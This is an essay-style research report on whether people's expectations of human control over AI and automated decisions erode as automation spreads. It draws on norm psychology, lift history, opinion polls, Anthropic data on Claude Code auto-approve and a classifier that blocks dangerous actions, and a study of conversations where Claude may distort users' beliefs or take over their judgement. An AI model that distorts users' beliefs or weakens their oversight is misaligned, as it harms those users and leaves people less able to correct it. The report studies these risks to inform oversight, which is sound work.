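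This resembles the mixed goal in Barlas and Yasarcan's model, with the ideal in place of the stated goal. For single quantities, the weight on the ideal works out at about 0.6 for television and 0.7 for lies told per week, but almost zero for bullying in middle schools. People thought that 27.6% of pupils were bullied on average, that 2.3% would be ideal, and that 27.3% was normal. They presumably don't approve of bullying, so "normal" must have meant little more than "usual". A survey in which people call automated decisions normal could be ambiguous in the same way.

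Only about 30 people answered each question, so these weights are rough. A later experiment provides better evidence that both the average and the ideal matter. Participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool for one second each, along with a grade for how well each tool worked. Some saw mostly short tools and others mostly long ones, and the best length varied at random. When participants then adjusted a slider to show a normal tool, both the average and the ideal length influenced their answers, though together they explained only 15% of the variation. Bear and Knobe also repeated the television study with a larger sample. Of the six quantities that had not fitted the pattern the first time, three again did not fit, so something besides the average and the ideal must affect what people call normal.

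If people's ideal doesn't change, what they consider normal should fall less than practice does. Suppose offices cut the share of refusals that a human reviews from 80% to 20%, while everyone's ideal remains 100%. If the "normal" share is an average with a weight of 0.6 on the ideal and 0.4 on practice, it would drop from 92% to 68%. It would drop further if the ideal also followed practice.

### Common behaviour and moral judgement

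People seem, to some extent, to judge behaviour as more moral when it is common. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on this. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) explains that participants watched others play a game in which each player could invest money for the benefit of the group or keep it. Participants then judged whether the choices were right and whether they deserved a penalty. They always considered generosity better than selfishness, but they judged each more favourably when it was common. They were also less willing to pay to punish selfishness when most players were selfish.

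In five experiments reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024), 2,270 people rated the behaviour in short scenes, then rated it again after learning that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing it. Learning that the behaviour was common made them rate it as more moral and more widely approved of, and learning that it was rare had a smaller, opposite effect. The size of the change varied considerably between experiments.

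People also revised their beliefs about other people's morals more than they revised their own morals. A woman who still wants a human to hear her appeal might therefore come to think that nobody else minds if one doesn't. She would keep her own standard but might see less point in defending it.

Participants also changed their ratings more for conventions, such as talking in a library, and for fairness, such as cheating in a test, than for harm, such as stealing a colleague's lunch. This fits the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory that people follow social norms because others do but hold to moral norms whatever others do. Whether common practice changes views about automation may therefore depend on why people want a human to decide. If they want a human judge because software might jail the wrong person, they are thinking about harm and should be harder to sway. If they want one because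 everyone deserves a hearing, they are thinking about fairness, where Deutchman and colleagues found some of the largest changes.

Whether people judge a behaviour normal also depends on how many different people they see doing it. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* (Endress and Ahmed, 2022), 144 people read about a traveller who spends ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In one city, he sees a woman in sunglasses at the bus stop every day. For some readers it was always the same woman, and for others a different one each day. When asked how likely the locals were to behave this way, readers answered favourably 71% of the time if they had read about ten different people and 45% if they had read about only one. The figures were 72% and 62% for whether the locals would find the behaviour acceptable, but only 64% and 61% for whether the readers themselves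 did, and the effect was clear only for morally neutral behaviour.

If this carries over to institutions, ten agencies that each automate a thousand decisions will do more to make automation seem acceptable than one agency that automates ten thousand. But the effect on readers' own judgements was small, which is a reason for caution. It could be larger for real institutions, since news about neighbours may move people more than stories about strangers in invented cities, or smaller, since people have firmer opinions about courts and hospitals than about sunglasses.

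### Favouring what already exists

A practice can gain support because it is already in place. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this effect status quo bias. They asked people to choose between options such as investments, and told some of them that one option was already in place. People chose an option more often when it was described this way. They may have chosen it without thinking it was better, because changing takes effort and people tend to regret a bad change more than a bad decision to leave things alone.

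The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall argued that people assume something is good because it exists, and better the longer it has existed. In one of their experiments, people thought more highly of acupuncture when they read that it was older. The strength of this tendency depends on how much a person resists change, according to *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016). In a reanalysis of earlier data, Americans who identified more strongly as Republican were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice.

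These biases can favour human control at first and software later. Before an office automates, human decisions are both the existing arrangement and the older one, so all three biases favour them. Once software is in place, it benefits from being the status quo, although human judgement still benefits from being older. People who resist change may therefore defend human judges today and, decades after a switch, defend the software just as firmly. Human control would then be harder to restore than it was to keep, even if nobody's opinion of the software had improved.

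### When breaking a rule does no harm

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different way that organisations can come to see how things are done as how they should be done, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber rings that should have sealed it.

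The design assumed that hot gas would never damage these rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had. But the shuttle had come home safely, and they concluded that the joint could tolerate some damage. When later flights came back with more damage, they widened their definition of acceptable to include it. Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures. They did not think they were taking reckless risks, because each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

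The loan officers at NatWest's lending centre lowered their standard because they were short of time. Deadlines also played a part at NASA, but each step seemed safe there because the previous one had done no harm. The longer such a record is, the more reassurance it should give. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe returns. Those flights had also all launched in warmer weather than Challenger did.

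Suppose an agency stops having its staff check an AI system's routine decisions, and nothing goes wrong in the next 10,000. If failures are independent and always noticed, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 decisions will fail. That is far better evidence than NASA had, and may justify fewer checks. But at a billion decisions a month, the scale of Anthropic's internal agents, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures a month. The estimate also doesn't hold if failures go unnoticed, as when a claimant wrongly refused a benefit never appeals, or if the agency then gives the system harder cases.

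The AI users who told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less after a run of good results may have been at the start of the same process, but the interviews do not show an organisation turning lighter checks into a rule. The Challenger case is only one history, and Vaughan studied it because it ended in disaster. Books are rarely written about organisations that relax an unnecessary rule and come to no harm. Some people at NASA's contractor also still held to the old standard. On the evening before the launch, several engineers argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them.

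### When a problem becomes rare

Standards can also rise as conditions change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Students for whom blue dots gradually became rare began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning students that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented this.

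In a more realistic version, 84 students decided whether to approve 240 proposals for scientific studies. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell in stages after the first 96, from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their success because they start to count milder cases.

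A survey of everyday norms suggests that standards can rise for some behaviour while they fall for most. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) compared norms in 26 societies with data from twenty years earlier. People had become more tolerant overall, but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to a shift in values towards liberty and care for others. The survey does not show whether the behaviour people now tolerate less had become rarer.

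A second laboratory has reproduced the widening of concepts, but only when people got no feedback on their answers. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the blue-dot task with 51 people online. Without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue dots became rare. When they learned after each answer whether it was correct, they called fewer dots blue instead. Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that many of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback did not widen their concept afterwards.

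### What should happen as human decisions become rarer

Levari and colleagues' result is compatible with eroding standards because the two apply to different situations. Their students became stricter when the problem became rare. In another of their experiments, blue dots became more common, and students then called fewer dots blue. Automation makes decisions without human involvement more common, so a person who regards such decisions as a problem should start to count fewer of them as one. She might at first object when software refuses a loan, and later object only when it decides a prison sentence. The experiments on common behaviour and moral judgement predict the same thing.

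Automation also makes human decisions rare, and people may then widen their idea of what a human decision is. When most clerks worked through the files themselves, people might not have counted a clerk's approval of the software's recommendation as a human decision if she hadn't read the file. If hardly any clerks still work through the files, people may start to count it. They could then report in a survey that humans still make many decisions, even though the clerks had almost no effective influence left. Nobody tells the public whether a human made a given decision, so the conditions resemble the experiments without feedback.

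When automation makes something people dislike rarer, their standards will probably rise. If AI systems make fewer serious mistakes, people may begin to treat small ones, such as a misspelt name or a day's delay, as serious. But companies could meet this stricter standard for accuracy with better software instead of more human involvement.

These predictions take findings from sessions in which people made hundreds of quick judgements about colours, faces and short research proposals, and apply them to changes that take years. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of making something more common only with colours. A closer experiment could show people a series of decisions ranging from fully human to fully automated, make the human ones rarer, and check whether people start to count a decision as human when a clerk only clicks "approve".

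As AI software improves and its errors become rare, feedback could determine how the people who check its decisions respond. Reviewers who never learn whether they were right may flag more and more harmless cases, while those who learn the outcome may flag fewer and miss real errors. In a simulated airport security task that Lyu and colleagues describe, people missed considerably more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. At work, reviewers probably hear more about their false alarms than about the errors they missed, because somebody has to deal with each false alarm. This would make them even more likely to miss errors. Planted errors, which can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, would also keep reviewers from encountering errors so rarely.

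## Expectations of human control from lift operators to AI agents

The experiments on common practice lasted minutes or hours, but people get used to automation over decades. With lifts, that change is complete. In the first half of the twentieth century, passengers in large American buildings rode with an operator who closed the doors, set the speed with a lever and stopped the car level with the floor, but today almost nobody expects one.

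### The lift operator

In 2015 NPR's *Planet Money*, with help from the lift historian Lee Gray, told the popular version of how passengers came to accept driverless lifts. These lifts existed by 1900, but they frightened passengers, who walked out again when they saw no operator. In September 1945 New York's lift operators and other building workers went on strike, and much of the city's office work stopped. Building owners then wanted lifts that could run without operators, and manufacturers won passengers over with advertisements, recorded voices and a prominent stop button. People often tell the story to suggest that the public will come to accept driverless cars too.

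Fear cannot explain the whole delay in adopting driverless lifts, although the strike happened and the industry worked hard to reassure people. Otis, the largest manufacturer, sold push-button lifts for private houses and small blocks of flats from the 1890s, and residents rode in them alone. The early ones answered one call at a time, which was adequate for a few families but impractical in an office tower during the morning rush. A tower needs machinery that can store many calls and coordinate several cars. Otis first installed a fully automatic system of this kind in an office building in 1950, in Dallas, so for much of the half-century of delay attributed to public fear, nobody could have bought a driverless lift for a busy skyscraper.

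The operator's job had also shrunk before it disappeared. In the 1920s Otis introduced a system in which the operator pressed the floor buttons and the machinery slowed and stopped the car. Passengers in the newest buildings therefore rode for years in lifts that were partly automatic but still had an operator at the controls. Once fully automatic systems were available, operators disappeared from most office buildings within about two decades. The economist James Bessen examined some 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator.

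Passengers kept some control over lifts and gained some: they now choose the floor themselves instead of asking for it, and they can hold the doors or sound an alarm. Inspectors check the machinery against safety codes. Other controls have become weaker. Many American lifts no longer have a stop switch that passengers can use, and the "close door" button often has no effect until the doors have stayed open for the minimum time that disability rules require. Passengers who press it before then have only formal influence over the doors.

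Passengers no longer expect a lift operator, but this doesn't show that they lowered their standards. If they wanted an operator because they feared a crash, they learned that the lift was safe without one. But they lost something if they valued having somebody to help with parcels and notice strangers, and most passengers today are too young to have known it. These two explanations are hard to separate now because nobody seems to have polled passengers at the time, and much of the evidence about their feelings comes from an industry that was trying to reassure them.

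Lifts are also an easy case for automation. A passenger who presses 12 and arrives at 9 knows at once that something is wrong, while a job applicant rejected by an AI system may not know whether the decision was a mistake. With AI, researchers can at least ask people what they think while the change is happening.

### Concern rose quickly and then stopped

The American polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, by age, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last column shows the percentage of adults who use ChatGPT, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

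| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | – |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 18 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 23 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 44 |

The comparison is most reliable from December 2022 onwards, because the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The ChatGPT figures come from separate surveys, whose question changed slightly in 2026.

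Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the eight months after December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of that period more than four in five adults were still not using it, so most people were probably reacting to what they had heard. Over the next three years the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled, but overall concern stayed the same, which suggests that using it did not make Americans as a whole more or less comfortable with AI.

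Overall concern has stayed flat, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The fall in the older group could mean that people are getting used to AI, or that they have learned it is less dangerous than they feared. The figures for each age group are less certain than the total because they come from fewer people, but both trends continued through the last two surveys.

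British surveys also show growing worry. In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in late 2022 to 72% in late 2024. This question is more closely related to human control than Pew's, because laws are one way people control AI. More recently, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after a week of public warnings about the technology, and Ipsos (2026) found record anxiety in Britain about technology in general. Still, half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

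Ipsos also surveys people in about 30 countries about AI each year. The share who said that products and services using AI made them nervous rose from 39% in the 2022 edition to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2024. The list of countries changed a little between editions, but nervousness followed the same pattern as in the United States, jumping when chatbots arrived and then levelling off.

None of these series shows concern fading as AI spread. This is evidence against the idea that people stop minding whatever becomes common, but their expectations of human control may still have fallen, because the concern could be about other things. In Pew's surveys, for example, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Someone who is afraid of losing their job to software may not care whether a human reviews their insurance claim.

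### Whether young people expect less

If generational amnesia were already affecting attitudes to AI, the youngest adults should be the least troubled by it, since they have the least experience of life without it. This seemed true in 2024, when 39% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of people over 65. By 2026 the gap had shrunk from 20 points to four.

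As with the surveys about fish, a gap between age groups in a single survey may reflect either ageing or a difference between generations. Repeated surveys let researchers follow a birth group as it ages, but changes between surveys may also reflect events that shift everyone's views at once. These three effects are hard to separate because any two of age, year of birth and date of survey determine the third. For example, a 25-year-old surveyed in 2026 must have been born in about 2001.

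Concern among people under 30 rose too fast for generational turnover alone to explain it. Between December 2022 and June 2026, people turning 18 replaced about three and a half of the group's twelve year-cohorts. If those who stayed in the group had kept the original 29% level of concern, the total would have reached only about 50%, even if every newcomer had been worried. It reached 55%, so many people must have changed their minds.

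Young adults are also the most pessimistic about the future, although they use AI more. Gottfried and colleagues' survey found that 48% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. Concern about jobs may again be part of the reason for the pessimism. The share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, a larger increase than in any other age group.

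There is no sign that young Americans are more relaxed about AI, but they may still expect less human control. A 20-year-old may dislike what AI is doing to the job market yet never have expected a person to read her job application. To find out, researchers would have to ask people of different ages how much human control they consider acceptable, and repeat the question until they could compare 25-year-olds in 2026 with 25-year-olds in 2036. None of these series does that yet.

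### Questions that come closer to control

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found in 2025 that about six in ten Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. New Space Economy (2025) gives the figure as 61%, up from 55% in 2024, and reports that 57% felt they had little or no control and 17% were comfortable with the amount they had.

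The rise from 55% to 61% in one year would be expected at this stage whether or not people's standards are eroding. People want more control when they have less than they think they should, so the question measures that gap. In the illustrative equations for human influence, the gap widened at first even in the population that gave no weight to a fixed standard.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a newer survey, in which Americans were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks but mostly did not want it to work without human oversight. Of the tasks in the survey, translating for patients had the most support and deciding on insurance claims had the least. Sixty percent of people were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable.

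These answers are closer to a standard because they concern what a human ought to do. A single standard for "AI" would be misleading, since people clearly want different amounts of human involvement in translation and in claims. The answers could become a useful baseline if Pew repeats the questions with the same wording. For now, they show what Americans wanted in June 2026, and nobody knows whether Americans would have wanted more human involvement in 2016.

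### What people let an agent do

Records of behaviour show the standards people act on rather than the ones they claim. The most detailed records concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, it originally asked permission before each action that could change something. Users could turn on "auto-approve" to let it work without asking, and they could interrupt it at any time.

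Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one instruction and the next), compared with about 5% for new users.

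Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked. These interruptions change what the agent does, so they are effective influence, and users who have given up checking each step may be making better use of their ability to interrupt.

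There are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder projects, which go wrong more often, and new users may not have found the auto-approve setting yet. Experienced users are also an unusual group. The data covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who were uneasy about the agent had probably stopped using it long before then. The comparison therefore can't show how much any one person changed.

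Some delegation also makes sense because the agent improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, the agent also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. This helps users only if it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic concedes that it may not.

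Step-by-step approval turned out to be weak control for many users. They approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were for harmless routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not show that control was weak. But when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, the same users rejected 39% of the plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to understand and there is only one to read.

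Many users had stopped approving individual steps. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users no longer have to approve each action, because a second AI system checks them and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers leave it running for longer, although it also published data to support the change. After that date, figures on how many people work without approving each step are much weaker evidence of what users want. Many will keep the new setting because it is the default, just as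 people in the survey tended to stay with whichever decision-maker was the default.

Most users still decide what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, one of three outside groups that Anthropic (2026) allowed to study its usage data, found something similar across a wider range of work. In over half of the conversations it analysed, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it unchanged.

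Human control may be easier to maintain in coding than in most other work. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and can usually restore the previous version if it doesn't. Someone who lets an agent negotiate a divorce settlement can't test the settlement this way or restore an earlier version.

### When people hand over their judgement

Delegation is most likely to involve people's values, as well as their chores, in personal conversations. Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues studied this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service in one week of December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered in a situation if she came to hold false beliefs about it, made value judgements that were not really her own, or acted against her own values. Losing a skill did not count, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she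 has GPS is not disempowered.

A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations that could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, asking whether to send a message now counted as mild, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life counted as severe.

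In a test against human raters, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers also warn against treating their rates as precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development, the largest category.

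In most of the serious cases, the user had asked Claude to take over. People asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative and what exactly to write, and then accepted the answer. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, and some of them said, "It wasn't me." Only 0.018% of conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way, but the true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

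The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The researchers could not identify the cause. New models came out at about that time, users may have become more willing to confide, and different people may have started leaving ratings. For instance, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have had technical failures to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up more of the rated interactions.

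Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when users had visibly acted against their values, which makes sense if they regretted it. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users gave no sign of regret.

This is a problem for any account in which discontent protects human influence. A balancing loop needs people to notice a gap, and someone who is pleased to have an AI judge for them notices none. But the ratings don't show that these users have lowered their expectations of themselves. People have always asked friends, priests and horoscopes what to do, and the researchers acknowledge that users may simply want to defer. Users also rated whole conversations, so nobody knows whether they would have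 preferred an answer that helped them think for themselves.

### How worry and delegation coexist

National totals don't show that the same people worry about AI and hand it more and more. In 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 49% used chatbots. The two groups need to overlap by only 1% of the population, so most of the worried people could be those who don't use chatbots.

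In practice there is a good deal of overlap. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers, and 51% felt lazy at least some of the time when they used it. Many of these people evidently know they are falling short of a standard for their own thinking, like the reviewer who called their poor checking a problem of discipline, because they would feel no guilt if that standard had slid all the way down.

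People can also delegate tasks to AI while worrying about its wider effects. More Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society (40%) than on themselves (31%). A paralegal can correctly believe that AI summarises contracts well and that her profession will suffer if everyone uses it. She benefits from each summary, while the harm to the profession hardly depends on whether she uses AI. She also looks slow if her colleagues use it and she doesn't. She could keep delegating for years without changing her mind about how much humans ought to decide.

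Delegation may also leave people with the control they care about most. A programmer who still rejects bad plans but no longer reads individual commands may think she has given up nothing important.

For these reasons, neither opinion nor behaviour directly measures a reference point. As in the equations, people who have lowered their expectations can be just as discontented as people who have not. Two people who switch off approval requests look identical in Anthropic's records, even if one has checked a thousand commands and found them sound and the other has stopped caring.

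### The question that would measure it

A survey could ask about the standard itself. It would have to name a particular decision and, like the proposed question about equally safe taxis, hold accuracy equal. For example: "Suppose software and trained officials made equally few mistakes in deciding who gets disability benefit. What is the least human involvement you would find acceptable?" The possible answers could be:

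1. No human takes part.
2. A human looks at the case only if the claimant appeals.
3. A human reads every refusal before it goes out.
4. A human makes every decision, with advice from the software.
5. A human makes every decision without software.

The options describe what the human does because people may come to count a clerk's click as a human decision.

People would also be asked, on the same scale, what they think happens now and what they think happened five years ago. If the level of involvement they called acceptable fell in the years after they noticed less of it, their standard would probably be following experience. If it stayed at option 4 while they reported that option 2 was now normal, they would have kept their standard and seen practice fall below it. If records showed that officials used to make every decision but people had forgotten this, that would be evidence of personal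 amnesia.

People give up nothing by choosing option 5, so the survey should also test whether they would accept a delay. It could tell a random half of respondents that a human decision takes three weeks longer. If the share demanding a human decision fell over the years only in that half, people would have become less willing to wait for human involvement, though they still wanted it.

The survey would need to question the same people every year with the same wording. It should also add new 18-year-olds, so that researchers could compare people of the same age born in different years. If the share of people who insist on a human decision were falling by one percentage point a year, separate surveys the size of Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 people would take about three years to detect it. That survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, which makes the margin for a difference between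 two such surveys about 2.5 points. Following the same people could shorten the wait. The first round has to come early, because researchers cannot go back and ask people what they would have accepted before they had an agent of their own.

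## How lower expectations could weaken the checks on further automation

A survey like that could show people's standards falling, but not whether the fall costs them any influence. It costs them influence only if lower standards make further automation easier, and that takes four links:

1. A company or government hands a function to AI, and people come to expect less say.
2. People who expect less say object less. Fewer of them complain, sue, pay extra for a human or let the issue decide their vote.
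3. Fewer objections mean less trouble for whoever wants to automate the next function.
4. With less trouble to fear, they automate it sooner, or automate something they would otherwise have left alone.

The strengths of the four links multiply. Suppose cheaper software leads to the automation of 100 functions, and each automated function would lead to one more if every link worked perfectly. If each link passes on 90% of its effect, the original 100 eventually lead to about 190 more. If each passes on half, they lead to about seven more, and if any link passes on nothing, they lead to none. Lower expectations could therefore do little harm if the other links are weak.

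### The evidence for each link

The first link has the most evidence, though most of it is not about AI. The bank's staff came to judge how much time an order deserved by how much they had recently been spending, and Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual weather within a few years. The evidence about AI is more limited, and some of it conflicts with this link, since people who have ridden in driverless cars want a manual override as much as people who have not.

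For the second link, the online study of British birds found that older people, who knew more about past numbers, also saw more need for conservation. This is only a correlation, and it concerns opinions rather than actions. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) is more relevant. It found that Americans became less keen on further increases in defence spending when the US government spent more, and keener when it spent less. People seem to push harder when the gap between what they want and what they get is larger. But defence spending has little to do with AI, and people may also stop objecting because they think objecting is useless, even if their standard hasn't changed.

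The third link assumes that objections cause trouble. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are right, falling expectations would do the public little harm through this route, because its objections were not achieving much.

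The fourth link is the most doubtful, because competition may drive automation whatever people expect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that regulation and taxes add to this pressure, because employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, meet safety rules and pay payroll taxes, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs.

One reply is that a law can bind all competitors at once. If every insurer must have a person read each refused claim, no insurer loses customers to a rival by doing so. Whether a legislature passes such a law may well depend on what voters expect. This doesn't work between countries, where a government that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fear one that does not. Expectations therefore probably matter most in places like courts and benefits offices, which have no competitors, and least in an arms race.

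### Which checks need people to be dissatisfied

Some checks on automation work only if people are unhappy with it, while others can work even when hardly anyone minds.

| Check | Who has to act | What can weaken it, apart from lower expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Many voters | Other issues decide how people vote |
| Consumer choice | Enough customers to keep a human service in business | Customers have less money, or the human service closes |
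| Strikes | Organised workers | AI can do the strikers' jobs |
| Litigation | One person with a claim and the means to pursue it | People never learn that software made the decision |
| Constitutional rights | A judge, once somebody brings a case | Courts read the right more narrowly |
| Professional duties | The doctor, engineer or police officer on the job | Fewer professionals take part, or they have too little time |
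| Technical limits | Nobody | Better AI |

Litigation requires only a little discontent. In a country where 99% of people no longer care whether a human reads their benefit claim, one stubborn claimant can still take the agency to court. Changing the policy through an election requires far more discontent, because a stubborn 1% will usually lose.

The last three checks also depend partly on expectations. A constitutional right can protect people who have stopped thinking about it, but judges and legislators belong to the same public and may come to share its idea of what is normal. Professionals can lower their own standards, as the bank's loan officers did without their customers' agreement. Technical limits don't depend on anyone's opinion, but a company that employs human reviewers mainly because its software makes mistakes will have little reason to keep them once the mistakes stop.

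### How losses in one area weaken the checks in another

If people lose influence over the economy, they might hope to use the state to win it back. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons this may fail.

The economy, the state and culture can influence each other harmfully as easily as helpfully. A government can regulate an industry, but a rich industry can also lobby the government and advertise to voters, as tobacco companies did for decades.

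Fixing a problem in one area can also make people more dependent on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state gains leverage over them because they depend on its payments. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may read.

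Finally, the incentive to automate applies in every area of society at once. Checks and balances rely on healthy institutions to correct one that goes wrong, so they help less when a company, a ministry and a newspaper all find AI cheaper than people.

People can lose leverage even if their expectations don't fall. A union whose members are as angry as ever has less leverage if the employer can run the plant without them. In the illustrative equations for human influence, the effects of lost leverage and falling expectations multiply, so if each alone would double the eventual loss, together they quadruple it.

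Expectations can also speed automation without affecting discontent. If a 19-year-old expects software to do most translation in ten years, she has less reason to train as a translator, and agencies that expect the same have less reason to train her. Ten years later, there are fewer good human translators, so the agencies need the software. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. People's predictions cause the damage, even if they still think a human ought to do the work.

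### Will people resist?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this treat people as onlookers. He says they include only feedback that worsens the loss of influence, and leave out the conflict that new technology has often caused. His examples are the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812), the Swing Riots of the 1830s (in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines), and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He also cites reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back. If reactance is strong, taking away people's say makes them object more, which is the reverse of the second link.

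Jedlička expects resistance to AI to grow. The workers it displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. It may hardly matter whether AI caused a round of redundancies, because people act against whatever they blame. They can also act before any harm occurs. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which anticipation of very powerful AI changes politics enough to redirect the technology.

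Kulveit and colleagues discuss boycotts, strikes, elections and protest, all of which push back against losses, so it is too strong to say that they consider only harmful feedback. They argue that AI will weaken these checks. A government with AI surveillance, for instance, could detect and break up unrest before it became dangerous. But they do not estimate how quickly the checks would weaken, or compare that with how quickly people might get angry.

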